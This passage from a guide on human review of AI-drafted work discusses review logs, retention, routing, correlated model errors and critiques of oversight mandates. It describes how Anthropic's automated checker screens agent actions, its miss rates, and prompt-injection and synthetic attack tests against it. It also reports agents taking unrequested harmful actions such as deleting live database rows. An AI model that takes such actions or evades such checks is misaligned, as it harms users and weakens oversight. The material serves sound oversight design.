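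Item records can help either side in a dispute over whether people took part. If reviewers gave specific reasons and sometimes changed decisions, the records support the claim that they did. Thousands of approvals at nine seconds each are evidence against it.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it reach ordinary drafting? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26: oversight, monitoring and logs | Organisations that use high-risk systems | No |
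| AI Act, Article 4: support for AI literacy | Every organisation that supplies or uses AI | Yes |
| UK rules on solely automated decisions | Organisations that make significant decisions about people | Rarely |
| General data protection law | Anyone who handles personal data | Yes, and it covers the review records too |

### What the records cost

Review records contain personal data. The record of the coat email includes what the customer wrote and bought, and other records will include details of illnesses and bereavements. A leak of the log could do as much harm as a leak of the inbox. Data protection law applies to logs even where the AI Act requires them. The shop should link each record to the customer's email instead of copying it, and give the record the same data class as the email.

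An organization's own log matters more when strict terms limit what its vendor can keep. For level 3 data, which the vendor is not allowed to retain, Oregon requires the agency to log every access and every request to the model. The agency's log may then be the only evidence of what happened, so it needs a backup and restricted access.

Timing data can turn into surveillance of staff. The coat record shows two minutes between opening and approval, and a manager with a month of such entries can see who is slow and who stepped away from the desk. A reviewer who knows that her manager ranks people by speed has a reason to check less. If he looks for suspiciously quick approvals instead, she can leave the email open without reading it. Times are useful for spotting impossible workloads, such as nine seconds per credit decision, but they are weak evidence that a reviewer checked carefully.

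The shop should be especially wary of software that scores its reviewers. The European Commission's AI Act page lists AI tools for managing workers as an example of high-risk AI. A tool that used these logs to rate employees could therefore be high-risk, even though the email tool is not.

Courts and regulators can demand records. Williams notes that the New York courts retain the prompts of judges and court staff as institutional records, which are open to audit and disclosure. At least one New York court has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material, but the case for protecting a shop's everyday refund prompts would be weaker. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can inspect the records of companies whose AI systems it supervises and order those companies to keep documents.

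A customer's lawyer could use some review records against the shop, such as an audit that found a 2% error rate the shop did nothing about, or a rejection note that reads "this thing always gets refunds wrong". Keeping no records is still worse for most companies, because a company accused of carelessness, as Air Canada was, would have no evidence that it had taken care. Reviewers should write their reasons as facts about the draft, and managers should record what they did about each audit.

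### How long to keep records, and who may open them

The table lists suggested rules for a small business. The six-month period for routine messages is based on the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, which doesn't bind the shop but is a reasonable benchmark.

| Record | How long to keep it | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the use | While the use continues, and until the deadline for legal claims about it | Any employee |
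| Item record for a routine message | Six months | The reviewer, auditors and complaints staff |
| Item record for a commitment-making or sensitive message | As long as the shop keeps the order record | The same people, with each access logged |
| Exact review times | 90 days, then only team averages | One named manager, for a stated reason |
| Planted-error and audit results | Two years, without customers' details | Auditors and the gate's owner; reviewers see their own results |

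When an item record expires, the shop can delete the text and any names but keep the month, model version, decision and type of error. That is enough to see whether wrong-policy errors are becoming rarer.

The shop should tell reviewers what it records and why. It shouldn't use review times to set speed targets, and it should examine one person's times only when planted errors or re-review have already pointed to a problem. Auditors should see no more than staff codes to identify reviewers, and blind re-review can be done without the codes.

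Deletion has to stop when a dispute begins. If a customer threatens to sue over a refund, the shop should keep every record about that refund, even any due for deletion the next day, because deleting them could look like destroying evidence.

These rules are useful only if staff can find the records. The IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that they cover the AI systems in question. The shop can test retrieval once a month by picking an email released three months earlier and asking a colleague to produce its full record within an hour.

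## When should human review be tightened, reduced or replaced?

A manager can use audit and planted-error results to decide whether a use of AI needs more human review, less, or a different safeguard. Managers should tighten review quickly and loosen it slowly, because a month of unnecessary checking wastes some staff time, but if the shop stops checking while 5% of its drafts are faulty, it sends about 200 bad emails in 20 working days.

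### Changes that call for stricter control

| Change | Example at the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The output starts to decide something important about a person | The refund tool begins to score customers for likely fraud | Treat the use as high-risk and check the law |
| The tool receives more sensitive data | Customers start attaching medical letters | Keep those messages out of the tool until someone approves it for that data |
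| An error could do permanent harm | The tool starts answering questions about allergic reactions | Send those messages straight to a specialist |
| The AI gains permission to act | An update lets the drafting tool issue refunds | Remove the permission, or treat the use as high-risk |
| Drafts outnumber what reviewers can read | Emails rise from 200 to 400 a day | Slow the drafting or add reviewers |

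The shop can set its volume limit with Naito's arithmetic. At 1.06 minutes per email, a reviewer with five free hours can handle about 283 emails a day. If 400 arrive, she has 45 seconds for each. Under Lijo's formula, this doubling from 200 emails a day nearly triples the errors that escape, from 3.4 to about 9.4 a day.

A better model can still leave reviewers with more faulty drafts. If an upgrade halves the error rate but the shop then drafts three times as many emails, the number of faulty drafts rises by 50%. Naito argues that where errors do severe harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate.

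Stanford University also asks for a new classification after an incident or near miss that reveals an unknown risk. A near miss can be an error that the review gate caught. If a reviewer stops a reply that contains another customer's address, nobody is harmed, but the shop learns that its tool can mix up accounts. When agents call other agents, Stanford requires the whole chain to have the controls of its most exposed agent.

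### The case for automated checks

A reviewer who reads every draft spends most of her time on sound ones. An automated checker could screen every draft without tiring and send her only the doubtful ones, giving her more time for each.

Adding a person to a good AI system can make its decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Working together lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, and raised it otherwise.

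Approving a draft is a decision, so the finding is a reason for caution about review gates. But "the better of the two alone" is a demanding standard, and a company rarely knows in advance which is better at its task.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system, Claude Code's automated checker. Safe actions, such as reading a file, skip the checker. For other actions, a fast first check answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. A slower second check reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Both see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved.

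When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts the user.

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Even 30% would be far lower than the paid testers' miss rate in Anthropic's 1,053-person experiment, though the two tests used different actions.

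### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

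Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least severity level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. The rate was lower with the automated checker at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison wasn't randomised, because users chose their own mode. Developers may prefer manual approval when they work on live databases, where any mistake is serious, and this would make manual approval look worse than it is. It could also look better than it is, because cautious people may choose it, and because automated sessions may run longer and so include more actions that could go wrong.

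Counting only flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer than the other when both are equally safe. Suppose 63 of the 10,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the safety system flags all of them. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also raise a flag, the rate is 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

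Commands can run under "manual approval" without a person seeing them. In June, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

A randomised trial would assign each session's mode by chance, count harm across all sessions and use graders who didn't know which mode each session had used. Until someone runs one, the comparison is reasonable evidence that manual approval, as developers practise it, isn't the safer option by default, but it can't show how much of the gap the checker caused.

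### The case for keeping people

A customer who is wrongly refused needs someone who can explain the refusal and correct it, but that doesn't by itself require a person to approve every email. A named manager can be accountable for the checker's settings, its error rate and the decision to rely on it. A person's approval of each reply matters more where the reply needs judgement, for example on whether to bend the returns policy for a bereaved customer.

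People also have information that a checker doesn't. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who types "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite a project's history. At the shop, a colleague may have promised a customer on the phone that she could return her coat in May. A checker given only her email and the policy would approve a refusal. AI judges are also poor at detecting omissions.

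A second AI model helps less than it seems to if both models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured "false agreement", the share of false claims that both accept. It depends on each model's error rate on false claims (*p*₁ and *p*₂) and on the correlation between their errors (*ρ*):

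false agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept 9.8%, so adding the second model roughly halves the misses instead of cutting them by four fifths. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the figure only to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A shop should therefore choose its second checker mainly for accuracy, and only secondarily for coming from a different developer.

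Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, in part by using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. In those classifier tests, pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

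For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false. The researchers used pairs of opposite claims, so half of the claims were false by design. Most emails drafted at a help desk are sound, so the figure there would be much lower.

The shop can also run a simple test without an answer key by asking its checkers about contradictory claims, such as whether the refund period is 14 days and, separately, whether it is 30. If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. But if both wrongly accept 14 and reject 30, their answers are consistent, and only someone who compares them with the policy will find the error.

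The big commercial models also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Deliberate attacks are another reason to keep people involved. An attacker can try many versions of a message on an automated checker until one passes, then use it on every company with the same checker. Apollo Research, a safety firm, tested Anthropic's checker with synthetic attacks. The checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded with the checker on, but only about 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result is weak evidence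 that the checker helps.

During a UK government test in July 2026, a human reviewer refused a harmful software change that an AI agent had proposed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that harm was narrowly avoided in several such cases through human vigilance rather than any reliable technical barrier.

### Green's objection to requiring oversight

A rule that requires human review could do harm even if everyone obeys it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. They rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, but he concludes from the research that people mostly can't. The promise of oversight still makes a flawed tool look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it should have rejected.

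When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

Green argues that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

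One reply is that oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The article proposes testing oversight before relying on it, which is close to Green's proposal.

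Another reply, from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), is that people may be failing because they were given the wrong role. Someone who monitors a system and has real power to intervene may protect the public better than someone who perfunctorily approves every case. This is plausible for a system whose faults show up as patterns, but less convincing for a single wrong refund email, which the customer would probably see before the monitor did.

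Later evidence mostly supports Green. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a European Commission study, reports that hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from an AI that wasn't designed to be fair as from one that was. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer may therefore notice a problem and still let it through.

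Studies also suggest that people do blame the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people in four studies to imagine a harmful mistake in a bank's lending team, without saying who had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that team member themselves. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that having the option to take control increases the blame on a person, even one who had no time to use it.

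These cases were imagined, and real managers would know more about what happened. Green also wrote about government algorithms, which often make decisions with much higher stakes than a coat refund. But his argument suggests that any company considering a drafting tool should ask whether it would accept the tool's error rate if reviewers caught only as many errors as the company's own tests show. The company should reject a tool that is acceptable only if reviewers catch nearly every error. It also shouldn't discipline a reviewer for missing errors at the rate its tests predicted.

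### Four arrangements compared

Under **review of every item**, a person approves each draft. Of the four options, only this one meets the definition of the moderate tier. It is worthwhile only if reviewers catch enough errors in the time they have.

**Risk-based routing** sends some drafts to a person and releases the rest after automated checks. Meta does this with software changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a model that scores how likely each change is to cause an incident, and gives the example of flagging 10% of changes while catching 60% of those that cause one. Changes from pre-approved automated recipes can qualify for automatic handling if they are among the lowest-risk 50%, changes from other automated sources if they are in the lowest 20%, and changes written by people, by default, if they are in the lowest 5%.

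A router that good would send the reviewer 20 of the shop's 200 daily emails, including six of the ten faulty ones. By Lijo's formula, she should spend about 2.9 minutes on each email, and she would catch 5.7 of the six errors. Checking would take 57 minutes a day instead of 213, but 4.3 errors a day would escape instead of 3.4. Counting an hour for each escaped error, the shop would still save time overall, but its customers would be slightly worse off.

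The router may send a risky item down the fast route, so *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends reviewing the routing decisions separately. The shop's full review of sampled routine messages would serve this purpose.

Under **random sampling**, a person reads a randomly chosen share of the drafts. Reading 20 of 200 emails a day stops at most a tenth of the errors on average, so sampling protects few customers. It is better for detecting a rise in the error rate. If 1% of drafts are normally faulty, a sample of 20 contains no errors on about four days in five. If a bad update raises the rate to 20%, the sample will almost certainly contain an error on the first day, but by then about 40 customers may have had a faulty reply.

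**Automated release with rollback** lets software release everything and relies on reversing faulty releases quickly. The harm depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. For example, the earlier fault breaks the checkout on one visit in 200. On a website with 100,000 visits a day, it affects about ten customers if the team restores the old version within 30 minutes, and about 167 if nobody notices for eight hours.

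The table lists the evidence that an organisation should have before it relies on each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Emails | Advertisements | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every item | Catch rates on planted errors, including omissions, for each class of message | Catch rates for unsupported claims and misleading images | Catch rates for planted bugs that the automated tests miss |
| Risk-based routing | The share of known faulty emails that the router would have sent to a person | The share of known false or sensitive claims that it would have flagged | The share of past incident-causing changes that it would have flagged |
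| Random sampling | Enough clean audits for that class of message, and a low cost per error | Proof that one faulty advertisement does little harm before anyone finds it | A record of harmless faults, and tests that block the serious ones |
| Automated release with rollback | Proof that corrections reach customers before they act on an error | The number of people who see an advertisement before staff can withdraw it | Timed drills in which the team detects a fault and restores both the software and the data |

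An organisation can collect evidence on the router without risk by running it in the background while people still review everything. If reviewers and auditors find 120 faulty emails in a month and the router would have sent 108 of them to a person, it would have caught 90% of the known errors. The true figure may be lower because this count leaves out errors that nobody found.

The shop could reasonably try routing or sampling for delivery-update emails, but it would then have to treat them as a use without individual approval. A reviewer should still check refund replies, because a customer may act on a wrong answer before a correction arrives. For advertisements, approving templates in advance is safer than relying on rollback, because withdrawing an advertisement doesn't reach the people who have already seen it.

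Code is the best candidate for less human review, because teams can test it before release, deploy it in stages and restore the old version. The need for review can still depend on the time of year. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that used to ban all changes during busy periods such as the holiday season, but has moved towards controls based on each change's risk. A shop could likewise allow low-risk changes in December and hold anything that affects the checkout until January.
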